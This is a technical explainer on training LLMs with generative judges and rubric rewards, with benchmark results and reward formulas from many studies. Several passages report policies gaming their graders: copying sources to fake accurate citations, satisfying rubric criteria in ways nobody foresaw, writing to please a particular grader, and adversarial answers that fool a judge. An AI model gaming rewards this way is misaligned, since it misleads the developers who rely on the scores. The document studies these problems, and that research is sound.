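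In each round of sampling for preference tasks, StepFun's judge has to assess 4,096 answers, 8 for each of 512 prompts. If it wrote 1,000 tokens about each answer (a modest figure assumed for illustration), it would produce about 4 million tokens per round. Eight votes per answer would raise that to 33 million. Comparing all pairs within each group, in both orders, would take 28,672 judgments instead of 4,096, which is a good reason to use the fixed reference. A judge that scores all eight answers in one text needs only 512 judgments, though each has to cover more material.

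Developers therefore give up some accuracy for speed. Raychev and colleagues found that majority votes over 5 or 16 judgments made their reasoning judges slightly more accurate, but they still used one judgment per order during policy training. To save time, DeepSeek-GRM's developers also suggest writing the principles for each prompt in advance and storing them.

Longer reasoning does not always justify the extra compute either. As a judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.9 on 300 RewardBench cases, slightly below the 86.0 that the much smaller DeepSeek-GRM scored on the full set. R1 did best of all on the reasoning cases, with 95.6, but scored only 73.3 on safety.

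### Training a judge by reinforcement learning

Because a judge is a language model, developers can train it by rewarding the text it writes. The judge receives a prompt containing the answers to compare and writes several assessments. The optimiser then reinforces the assessments that end in the right verdict.

Developers build generative reward models to judge answers that no program can check, such as essays and advice. To train these judges, they use a reward that a program can compute, based on whether the judge's verdict agrees with a label that already exists. Someone must therefore know the right verdict beforehand. The labels are a proxy for good judgment, and the judge can inherit any flaws in them.

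DeepSeek-GRM is trained with self-principled critique tuning, which starts with fine-tuning. An older DeepSeek model writes three judgments of each labelled example. The developers discard judgments that disagree with the label, along with examples that the model always gets right. For hard examples, they also try including the right answer in the prompt as a hint, but the model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

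Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows, with the reward

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the labelled best answer gets the highest score, without a tie} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a single answer, the score has to match a label of right or wrong. The 237,000 examples come from DeepSeek's own data and public preference sets, and the developers relabelled part of one public set because its quality was poor. They also needed a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, because with a weaker one the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of case, such as ordinary chat. The reinforcement learning run took 15.6 hours on 128 A100 GPUs, after 19.2 hours of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average score from 66.1 to 68.7, and the full method reached 69.9.

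For **Step 3.5 Flash**, StepFun fine-tunes its judge on judging prompts and then applies reinforcement learning to preference pairs. The loss is $-\log \sigma(c)$, where $c$ is the judge's confidence in the answer labeled as better, and it resembles the loss of a scalar reward model. Unlike DeepSeek's reward, which treats narrow and clear wins alike, this loss trains the judge's level of confidence. That level matters because it later becomes the policy's reward.

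Neither formula penalises a judge for picking the right answer for a bad reason. StepFun adds MetaRM, a verifier that checks the judge's reasoning and lowers its training reward if flawed logic led to the correct preference. DeepSeek's similarly named filter is used only after training, to select critiques. In a trial of 200 training steps, the judge did 0.5 to 3 per cent better on every benchmark with MetaRM than without it.

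*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from Huawei, trains a judge that marks an answer criterion by criterion. Several frontier models first mark the same answer, giving no credit, half credit or full credit for each criterion, and the median mark for each criterion becomes its label. If three models give 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the judge should give 0.5. Where a program can check a criterion, the judge must instead extract the right value from the answer. The judge's reward is the share of criteria it gets right, plus a reward for valid formatting, and does not depend on its written reasoning.

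The untrained judge handled 71.7 per cent of criteria correctly, meaning in agreement with the frontier models. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 94.3 per cent and reinforcement learning to 95.0 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement came from imitation during fine-tuning. Part of the initial gap was procedural, because the untrained model often chose the wrong way to process a criterion. If most of the frontier models are too generous towards confident prose, their median judgement is too generous as well, and a judge that matches it still gets a perfect score.

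*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyses another problem with rewarding only the verdict. A critique that reaches a verdict by luck earns the same reward as one that reaches it by careful checking, and every token in both receives the same training signal. Skills from different areas can also interfere with each other. When the researchers added training data for mathematics, code and safety in turn, a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6 to 96.4 per cent with the mathematics data, then fell to 94.0 with code and 92.6 with safety.

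Their remedy is to train a specialist judge for each area and use all of them to teach a single student. Training compares the specialists' token probabilities with the student's at every point in the student's critique, which provides feedback on the reasoning as well as the verdict. This improved average accuracy by about 5 per cent, in relative terms, over mixed training. However, the specialists themselves learned from verdict labels, so the more detailed feedback still depends on the same labels.

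GRPO's normalization can also cancel a reward that developers meant to give. Raychev and colleagues gave a correct verdict 1 point, and a second point if the majority verdict was correct in both orders of the two stories. Within a group of judgments of one ordering, the bonus raised every correct judgment's reward from 1 to 2. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removed this increase, so the judges had no extra incentive to be consistent.

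### How accurate are the judges?

The standard test is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly the work of the Allen Institute for AI. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them previously unused questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six areas, the judge has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good judge should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly preferring one correct colour to another.

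| Judge | Type | Average | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | Scalar | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit (72 billion) | Generative | 82.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 76.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 89.5 |

A small scalar model ranked first, ahead of general-purpose models that cost far more to run. Gemini was clearly better at mathematics, where working through the problem helps. All four models struggled with instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which a program can easily check.

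The ranking changes on research reports, where the best generative judges beat the best scalar model. *DeepResearch RewardBench* has 331 test cases: 160 pairs of reports, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four. The reports in each group are within 10 per cent of each other in length, so a judge cannot win by choosing the longest. Among 19 judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 78.9, followed by two versions of Qwen3-235B at 77.8. The best scalar model scored 63.8, and Skywork's model, which won on RewardBench 2, scored 61.6. Random guessing would average roughly 32. GPT-4.1 was the best judge of pairs, at 91.9 per cent, but picked the best of three reports only 60.1 per cent of the time.

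The labels in this benchmark come from Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored the reports against detailed rubrics. Reviewers who had or were studying for a PhD removed cases where they completely disagreed. The leading judge belongs to the same model family as one of the labellers. The judges did not see the rubrics, and in a manual review of 52 failures, 63.5 per cent came from judging the reports on qualities that were not in the rubric.

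All the scores in both benchmarks are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate how well the best current models could judge. Later results can be hard to compare with these scores. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases for developing its judging instructions, and averages three runs.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

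Benchmark accuracy predicts a judge's performance better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. Most of the tasks were in areas where correct answers exist, such as mathematics, code and factual recall, so the correlation may not hold for fiction or advice.

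Benchmark scores were a weaker predictor of how well reward models worked in training. The same team used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good ones. Some high-scoring models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from the policy's. The team advises developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than use the finished reward model.

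Other comparisons are no more encouraging. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse trained policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on individual users' preferences, compared its ranking of reward models with the ranking of the policies they trained. The rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and two rival benchmarks managed 0.14 and 0.03. (The reported values are what a ranking of just six models would produce, so they are very rough.)

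Raychev and colleagues ran the most direct test of generative judges, on creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. They used this model as the standard of quality to label story pairs for smaller judges, some of which reasoned before choosing while others just named the winner. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but when both kinds were used to train policies, the judges that only named a winner produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

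When the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses, peaked at 961 with the answer-only judge and at 803 with the reasoning judge. With the reasoning judge, the rating then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 that a policy reached with an untrained reasoning judge.

This doesn't prove that reasoning makes a judge worse as a source of rewards. The reasoning judges were also trained differently, by reinforcement learning rather than imitation. The 32-billion-parameter standard was an answer-only model trained by imitation, so it may make the same mistakes as the judges that did better. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

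Part of this objection does not apply to a second finding, because it compares reasoning judges with each other. Some checkpoints from the middle of a reasoning judge's training produced better policies than later checkpoints that were more accurate. This fits the earlier warning that a judge can become less accurate as the policy changes.

Huawei's team found a similar gap when they tested their judge on 1,000 bad answers designed to fool it. The judge was 95.0 per cent accurate on ordinary answers but gave undeserved credit to 18.0 per cent of the bad ones. Without the program that checks extracted values, that error rate rose to 21.2 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary answers also rose slightly, to 95.3 per cent, so a benchmark of ordinary answers alone would have ranked the more easily fooled judge higher.

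## How does a rubric turn an open-ended answer into a reward?

A rubric replaces the hard question of how good an answer is with a list of easier questions, such as whether it recommends a safe dose. For each response the policy writes, a rubric grader answers every question on the list. A formula then combines the results into one number, which GRPO uses like any other reward.

### From marks to a reward

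Training with a rubric takes four steps:

1. Before training, a person or a model writes criteria for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight.
2. During training, the policy writes a group of answers to the prompt.
3. The grader marks every answer against every criterion.
4. A program combines each answer's marks into a reward and passes it to GRPO.

For the combining step, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average. With $k$ criteria, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

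$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not.

RLVR is the special case with a single criterion. If $k = 1$, $w_1 = 1$, and $c_1$ is a program that compares the answer with the known solution, the formula reduces to $r = c_1$, the ordinary reward for a mathematics problem. The same training code can therefore handle both kinds of task, but the rubric reward is less reliable when a model decides the value of each $c_j$, as is usually the case.

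Dividing by the total weight puts the rewards for all prompts on one scale from 0 to 1. This makes little difference in standard GRPO, which rescales the rewards anyway. Subtracting the group's mean reward matters more. A criterion that every answer meets, or that every answer fails, adds the same amount to every reward, so the subtraction cancels it and the policy learns only from criteria on which its answers differ.

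### A medical example

In one question from the dataset that Gunjal and colleagues released, a 65-kilogram man has dangerously acidic blood, and the task is to decide how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer is to start with only about 150 mEq, because correcting too fast is risky.

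The criteria below are shortened versions of those in that dataset, with the weights the researchers used in training. The two answers are invented. Answer A recommends 150 mEq and explains that a full correction would be risky in acidosis this severe, but shows no arithmetic. Answer B applies the formula to the patient's values and then recommends all 780 mEq.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B |
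|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then lowers the dose | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
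| Avoids the pitfall of leaving out the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The weights add up to 5.3, so the rewards are

$$r_A = \frac{1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9}{5.3} = 0.55, \qquad r_B = \frac{1.0 + 0.7}{5.3} = 0.32$$

The safer answer gets the higher reward, but B still gets a third of the marks while recommending five times the reference dose, because adding up the points lets good arithmetic offset a dangerous error. The margin also depends on careful grading. B does show the steps to 780 mEq, so its reward would rise to 0.45 if the grader overlooked the second half of that criterion.

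The pitfall item is worded here so that avoiding the pitfall earns marks. In the released data it has a weight of −1, compared with 5 for an essential item, so the missing warning would count for much less than it does in the table. GRPO compares each reward with the average for its group, so if the policy's other answers averaged 0.6, training would make both A and B less likely.

### What *Rubrics as Rewards* tested

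Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics. Both were given a reference answer for each question and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, graded them.

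The researchers compared two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the grader marks each criterion separately and the formula combines the marks. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole list and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. Implicit aggregation worked best overall. It avoids hand-set weights, but a developer can no longer see which criterion lowered an answer's score.

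In the simplest baseline, the same grader rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations with criteria from physicians, and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, did worse than rubrics made for each question.

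GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that this grader scores highly. GPQA-Diamond is less exposed to this problem because it is multiple-choice, and a program can usually extract the chosen letter. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was smaller, but a multiple-choice test also gives less credit for a fuller answer.

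A smaller experiment shows what the rubric adds to the information it is based on. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the grader received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model's rubric, written without the reference | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| A model's rubric, written with the reference | 35.9 |

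A reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points, and a rubric alone raised it by 8.1. Using the reference to write the rubric raised the score by 12.0 points, about 4 more than only showing the reference to the grader.

Rubrics helped even when a small model wrote them. Without references, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2, and rubrics by Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model no larger than the policy, led to 31.9. A grader with no rubric led to 23.9, so much of the benefit in this experiment came from having a rubric at all. Rubrics also helped small graders. In a separate test, a policy scored 26.7 when Qwen-7B-Instruct graded with rubrics and 25.3 when GPT-4o-mini graded without them.

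Differences of about a point mean little, because what appears to be the same recipe scored 35.9 in one table and 37.2 in another. The physicians' rubrics and the best model-written ones are therefore roughly equal. The categories also look less important, since the score was 38.8 without category labels and 37.2 with them, and removing the pitfall criteria left it at 37.2. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9.

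### Who writes the criteria?

Experts are the natural choice to write criteria when mistakes could do serious harm. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). Few developers can afford to hire experts on that scale for a training set, which may need tens of thousands of prompts and new criteria whenever the prompts change.

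Having a strong model write the rubric from a reference answer is much cheaper, but the reference may supply little of the content. In another example from *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reference is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, on topics including polarity and the chemistry of emulsifiers, and only one restates the reference. The other six come from the wording of the question and from claims about chemistry that o3-mini supplied.

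Source documents can supply more of a rubric's criteria. Chen and colleagues describe one project that extracts criteria from academic survey articles and another that converts the structure of court judgments into legal checkpoints. Using sources helps most where a model's own knowledge is likely to be outdated or sparse, although somebody still has to choose trustworthy ones.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), mostly the work of the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describes the largest model-written collection covered here, with rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, first write criteria with a sample answer in view. A model then merges their lists. Finally, it is given two of the best answers and adds criteria that separate exceptional answers from excellent ones. For code,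 a criterion that the program be correct might become one that it also handle a rare input efficiently.

These rubrics made a large difference to training. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 47.7 on HealthBench after training on the medical questions and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and 62.1 when the researchers kept the questions and replaced the rubrics. A separate ablation on medical data suggests where the improvement came from:

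| How the rubrics were made | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 writes them directly | 60.9 |
| With a sample answer and written principles | 63.8 |
| With several models' criteria merged | 65.0 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 |

The elaborate procedure added 5.3 points, while rubrics written by GPT-5.1 without it reached 60.9. GPT-4o had written the older medical rubrics, so the stronger writer probably explains much of the rise from 47.7 to 60.9, though the two experiments may not have used the same questions. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that the writer's strength hardly mattered. The number of criteria may partly explain this, because RubricHub's medical rubrics have more than 30 on average and HealthBench gives credit for each relevant point an answer covers.

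Li and colleagues also report a HealthBench score of 69.3, above the 67.2 of OpenAI's GPT-5. They first trained their higher-scoring model to imitate GPT-5.1 answers selected with the rubrics. Reinforcement learning without this stage produced the 66.2 in the table, so rubric-based rewards account for most of the result, and the imitation stage added the last three points.

The choice of grader also mattered. On 940 criteria, a 7-billion-parameter grader agreed only moderately with people, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Graders with 30 billion or more parameters had kappas between 0.74 and 0.80. Adding pitfalls with negative weights lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. The researchers attribute the drop to graders' poor accuracy on negative criteria, which may also be why pitfalls did not help in the earlier study.

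### Training a model to write rubrics

None of the methods so far checks whether a rubric leads to the right verdict. A developer with preference pairs can check this directly by rewarding a rubric if it helps a judge choose the answer that people preferred.

Rubric-ARM applies the idea to general requests. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train two copies of Qwen3-8B. One, the generator, reads the prompt and writes a rubric. The other, the judge, reads the prompt, the rubric and two answers, and chooses one. Both learn from the same signal,

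$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judge's choice matches the preference label} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with an extra reward for the judge if it works through every criterion in the required format. The generator never sees the two answers, so it cannot simply write the verdict into the criteria.

Training alternates between the judge and the generator, keeping one fixed while the other learns, so that neither learns from a model that is itself changing. The judge goes first because a weak judge gives the generator noisy rewards. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on a set of judging benchmarks from 74.8 to 72.4 per cent.

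One test prompt asks whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically. The first criterion in Rubric-ARM's rubric for this prompt requires an answer to address thumb wars directly, and its judge rejects a long reply about armed conflict. A competing judge without a rubric chooses that reply.

The untrained pair averaged 58.9 on the same benchmarks. An earlier system with a separately fine-tuned generator and judge reached 70.1, and Rubric-ARM reached 74.8. As with Huawei's grader, most of the improvement came from imitating existing examples, and reinforcement learning added less.

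To turn choices between two answers into a reward, Xu and colleagues have the policy write a baseline answer by always picking its most probable next token. The judge compares every other answer with this baseline twice, once in each order, and the reward is the share of the two comparisons that the new answer wins (0, 0.5 or 1). Training with this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's score on the strictest measure of IFEval from 72.5 to 76.2 per cent. Training with a reasoning judge that used no separate rubric generator raised it to only 73.6 per cent. This is good evidence of real improvement, because IFEval scores answers with rules rather than a model. However, it covers only explicit instructions, which are the part of an open-ended task that a program could have checked anyway.

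Research reports are a harder case. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with at least three experts judging each pair. The researchers used GRPO to train a rubric generator. It received +1 if its rubric gave the preferred report the higher weighted score and −1 if not. The reward also included a model's assessment of the rubric and a penalty for invalid formatting.

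| Method | Agreement with the experts' choice (per cent) |
|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8 |
| GPT-5 rating each report, no rubric | 60.3 |
| Rubrics by GPT-5 | 60.8 |
| Rubrics by the trained generator (Qwen3-30B) | 65.7 |

The general rubric did no better than chance. GPT-5 scored only half a point higher when it wrote a rubric for each question than when it rated the reports directly. A rubric evidently helps only if it contains the criteria that experts care about, and a much smaller model trained on the preference data identified those criteria better than GPT-5 did unprompted.

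Two experts agreed on 71.4 per cent of comparisons, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling. The true ceiling is probably higher, because the labels are majority votes, which are less noisy than one expert's opinion. A good predictor of the majority can therefore match the labels more often than two experts agree with each other.

Training with the learned rubrics also produced better research agents. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions, an agent built on the open model Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 41.8 before this training, 43.4 after training with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 after training with the learned ones. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the rubrics themselves, because model judges scored the benchmark, a model judge also supplied the training rewards, and the experts never compared the trained agents' reports. The comparison with GPT-5's rubrics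 is still informative, since both agents were trained with a model judge and were scored on the same benchmark.

### Why fixed rubrics stop discriminating

A rubric that works at the start of training can stop providing a signal as the policy improves. Suppose four of ten equally weighted criteria separate the policy's early answers. If every answer later meets those four and fails the other six, all the answers get the same reward. Every advantage in GRPO is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the rubric even though its answers still fail most of the criteria. A policy can also find a way to satisfy a criterion that the rubric's writer did not foresee, and a fixed rubric will keep rewarding it.

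Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, change the rubric while training continues. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes starting criteria from the results. These stay in use throughout. At each training step, three more things happen:

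- GPT-4.1 reads the policy's latest answers together with the existing rubric and proposes new criteria. Some reward strengths that the rubric has missed, such as a relevant fact that one answer found. Others penalise bad habits, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate.
- GPT-4.1-mini gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.
- A program discards added criteria on which all answers score the same, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps a limited number from the top.

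This ranking selects the criteria that best separate the current answers, but those may not be the most important criteria. If every report omits the same safety warning, scores on a criterion about that warning have no variance, so the criterion is dropped from the added list, even though it could have become useful as soon as one report included the warning. The permanent criteria offer some protection against this.

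Changing the rubric during training improved scores modestly. Models trained with only the starting criteria scored up to 2 points lower on average, and the gap widened over time, as one would expect if fixed criteria gradually become less useful. Both versions beat a control that received random rewards. After 500 steps, the average was 56.7 with starting criteria grounded in search results, compared with 55.6 for criteria from a model's memory and 54.8 for one general rubric.

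Larger models contributed to DR Tulu in more than one way, and the average over four report-writing benchmarks helps to separate them.

| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 31.9 |
| After imitating GPT-5's searches and answers | 53.9 |
| After 1,000 further steps, with Qwen3-8B writing and grading | 58.3 |
| After 1,000 further steps, with GPT-4.1 writing and GPT-4.1-mini grading | 59.6 |
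| Final model, after longer training | 65.6 |

Imitating GPT-5 brought the largest gain, 22 points. In the reinforcement learning stage, replacing both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model that DR Tulu started from, preserved 4.4 of the 5.7 points gained. Shao and colleagues conclude that their method does not need a stronger model. That is mostly convincing, but they say only that Qwen3-8B wrote the criteria added during training, so stronger models may still have written the starting ones.

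People wrote or verified the criteria in the four benchmarks, but models apply them. Short factual questions with known answers provide another check. Average accuracy on these questions rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent during reinforcement learning, even though this stage used only long-form prompts. A policy that had just learned to score well with a grader of reports would not be expected to improve on them.

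### Can a model improve by grading itself?

Most of these projects leave some doubt about how much a stronger model contributed. Rubric Curriculum RL uses no stronger model in training. A frozen copy of the untrained policy does all the judging, so any improvement has to come from the model being better at judging answers than at writing them.

Motwani and colleagues had already shown that a small model can pick out its own better stories. They also work out when this ability should turn into progress under training. Take two answers to the same prompt, let $\Delta$ be the difference in their true quality, and let $q$ be the probability that the judge prefers the better one. Choosing the judge's favourite instead of a random answer raises expected quality by

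$$\text{Gap} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\big]}_{\text{diversity}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\big]}}_{\text{judging skill}}$$

If answers differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. For a small, idealised training step of size $\beta$, average quality rises by about $\tfrac{\beta}{2} \times \text{Gap}$. The gap must stay positive as the policy changes for quality to keep rising. It falls to zero if the policy's answers become equally good or if the judge can no longer tell them apart. It turns negative if the policy starts producing answers that the judge wrongly prefers, and further training then makes the policy worse.

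The method tries to keep the gap positive with two measures. The judge compares answers in pairs, one criterion at a time, and an answer's reward on criterion $m$ is the share of the other $G - 1$ answers in its group that it beats:

$$R^{(m)}_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge prefers } i \text{ to } j \text{ on criterion } m\big]$$

Unlike a checklist score, this reward cannot reach its maximum for every answer at once. The other measure is a curriculum in which training on stories starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest.

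The interval of 100 steps comes from a test that trained each model on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. The models kept improving on their criterion for 200 steps, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. After that point, the criterion still distinguished between answers but was no longer a good measure of overall quality. A variance filter like DR Tulu's would not detect this change.

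With Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5 per cent of the time. Since people made these choices, the improvement over the starting model cannot be an artefact of model judges. The annotators did not compare the method with ordinary rubric training, so its advantage there rests on models' opinions. Three outside judges chose between each trained model's stories and those of the starting model:

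| Outside judge | Ordinary rubric training, win rate (per cent) | Rubric Curriculum RL, win rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.1 | 69.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9 | 65.4 |

All three favour the new method, but not on every measure. When Claude scored stories against a rubric instead of comparing them, the trained model received 40.0 points and the starting model 40.8. Win rates over the starting model rose with the size of the Qwen3 model, from 54.6 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2 per cent at 14 billion. This is consistent with the idea that models learn more from their own work when they are better at judging it.

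On HealthBench, the method improved the score by 14.6 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for ordinary rubric training and 13.5 per cent for training with a separate rubric for each question. On the subset whose criteria several physicians had confirmed, the improvements were 25.4, 7.5 and 10.5 per cent respectively. Nearly all of the method's improvement came from the curriculum. Without pairwise comparison, it still improved the two scores by 13.4 and 23.9 per cent. Whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects is easier to mark in isolation than the plot of a story, so comparing answers adds less.

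The health result depended more on outside help than the story result did. The researchers built their 13 general criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so training drew on physicians' knowledge of what the test rewards, even though no stronger model graded the answers. The method also requires more judgments than a checklist. With eight answers per prompt and all 13 criteria active, comparing every pair once takes 364 judgments, while checking each answer against each criterion would take 104.

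## Can a learned judge train a model to write well?

DeepSeek finished R1 without a reward model it trusted for long training on writing. Several groups have since tried to build one. Human readers mostly prefer what these groups' models write after training with the new reward models to what they wrote before. But stronger claims, such as that a model's prose is close to an expert's, rest on evaluations by other models.

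### Judges with tastes of their own

A judge's accuracy is hard to measure because sensible readers can disagree about which version of a story or speech is better. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several judges on pairs of Chinese texts from Alibaba, their employer. The better text in each pair was labelled, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Judge | Cultural and creative writing | Everyday copywriting | RewardBench |
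|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's scalar model | 64.7 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Alibaba's generative judge | 57.5 | 54.8 | 87.4 |
| Skywork's scalar model (27 billion parameters) | 56.4 | 56.3 | 94.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.0 | 46.8 | 84.2 |

All four judges did far better on RewardBench, where more of the items have a clearly better answer. The labels may explain part of the gap, since no judge can predict choices on which readers are evenly split. Averaging over many readers may help, since Raychev and colleagues' judge of Reddit stories, which learned from vote counts, was far more accurate than any of the four.

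These judges are all from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones show a more specific weakness, a bias towards machine-written prose. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes a test that Meta's researchers published that September in a post called *Towards RL for Superhuman Text*. They took published computer-science papers, removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement. A judge then compared the replacement with the expert's original, in both orders. The researchers asked for replacements within about 15 per cent of the original's length, because early ones were two or three times as long.

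Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric of grading criteria for each task, the machine-written section scored higher every time. Meta found that these rubrics tended to penalise experts for leaving things out on purpose and to reward breadth and smooth prose. For example, an abstract that mentions every experiment will meet more criteria than one that sticks to the main result.

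These figures are evidence of bad judgment only if the originals are better, as the test assumes. Some published introductions are poor, and a strong model that has read the rest of the paper might improve on them. That explanation is less plausible for the rubric result, because it would mean that no expert in the sample wrote a better section than the model.

There is separate evidence that machine prose is hard to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that frontier models overuse rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, inanimate subjects, and clauses that drop "that", as in "the method the team chose". People need extra effort to process these constructions. A language model uses the same computation for an easy word as for a hard one, so its scores may not reflect that effort.

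Wolfe writes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that the known biases of model judges include a preference for longer answers and a preference for their own outputs. Meta's length limit addresses the first bias but not the second.

### Comparing a policy's texts with each other

Jia and colleagues built their generative judge only for writing, from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. It works like DeepSeek-GRM, except that it always compares two texts and adds its own task-specific principles to a general set of writing principles. Its scores run from 0 to 10 and can be fractions.

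They began with 30,000 writing pairs and used a scalar model to select about 10,000 with a clear winner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged 1,000 of these in both orders. It favoured the first text about 60 per cent of the time, and only about half of the pairs got the labelled verdict both ways. Those critiques served as examples for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that depends on the scores $S_c$ and $S_r$ of the labelled better and worse texts:

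$$R = \begin{cases} \min\!\big(1, \tfrac{S_c - S_r}{2}\big) & \text{if } S_c > S_r \\ 0 & \text{if } S_c = S_r \\ -1 & \text{if } S_c < S_r \end{cases}$$

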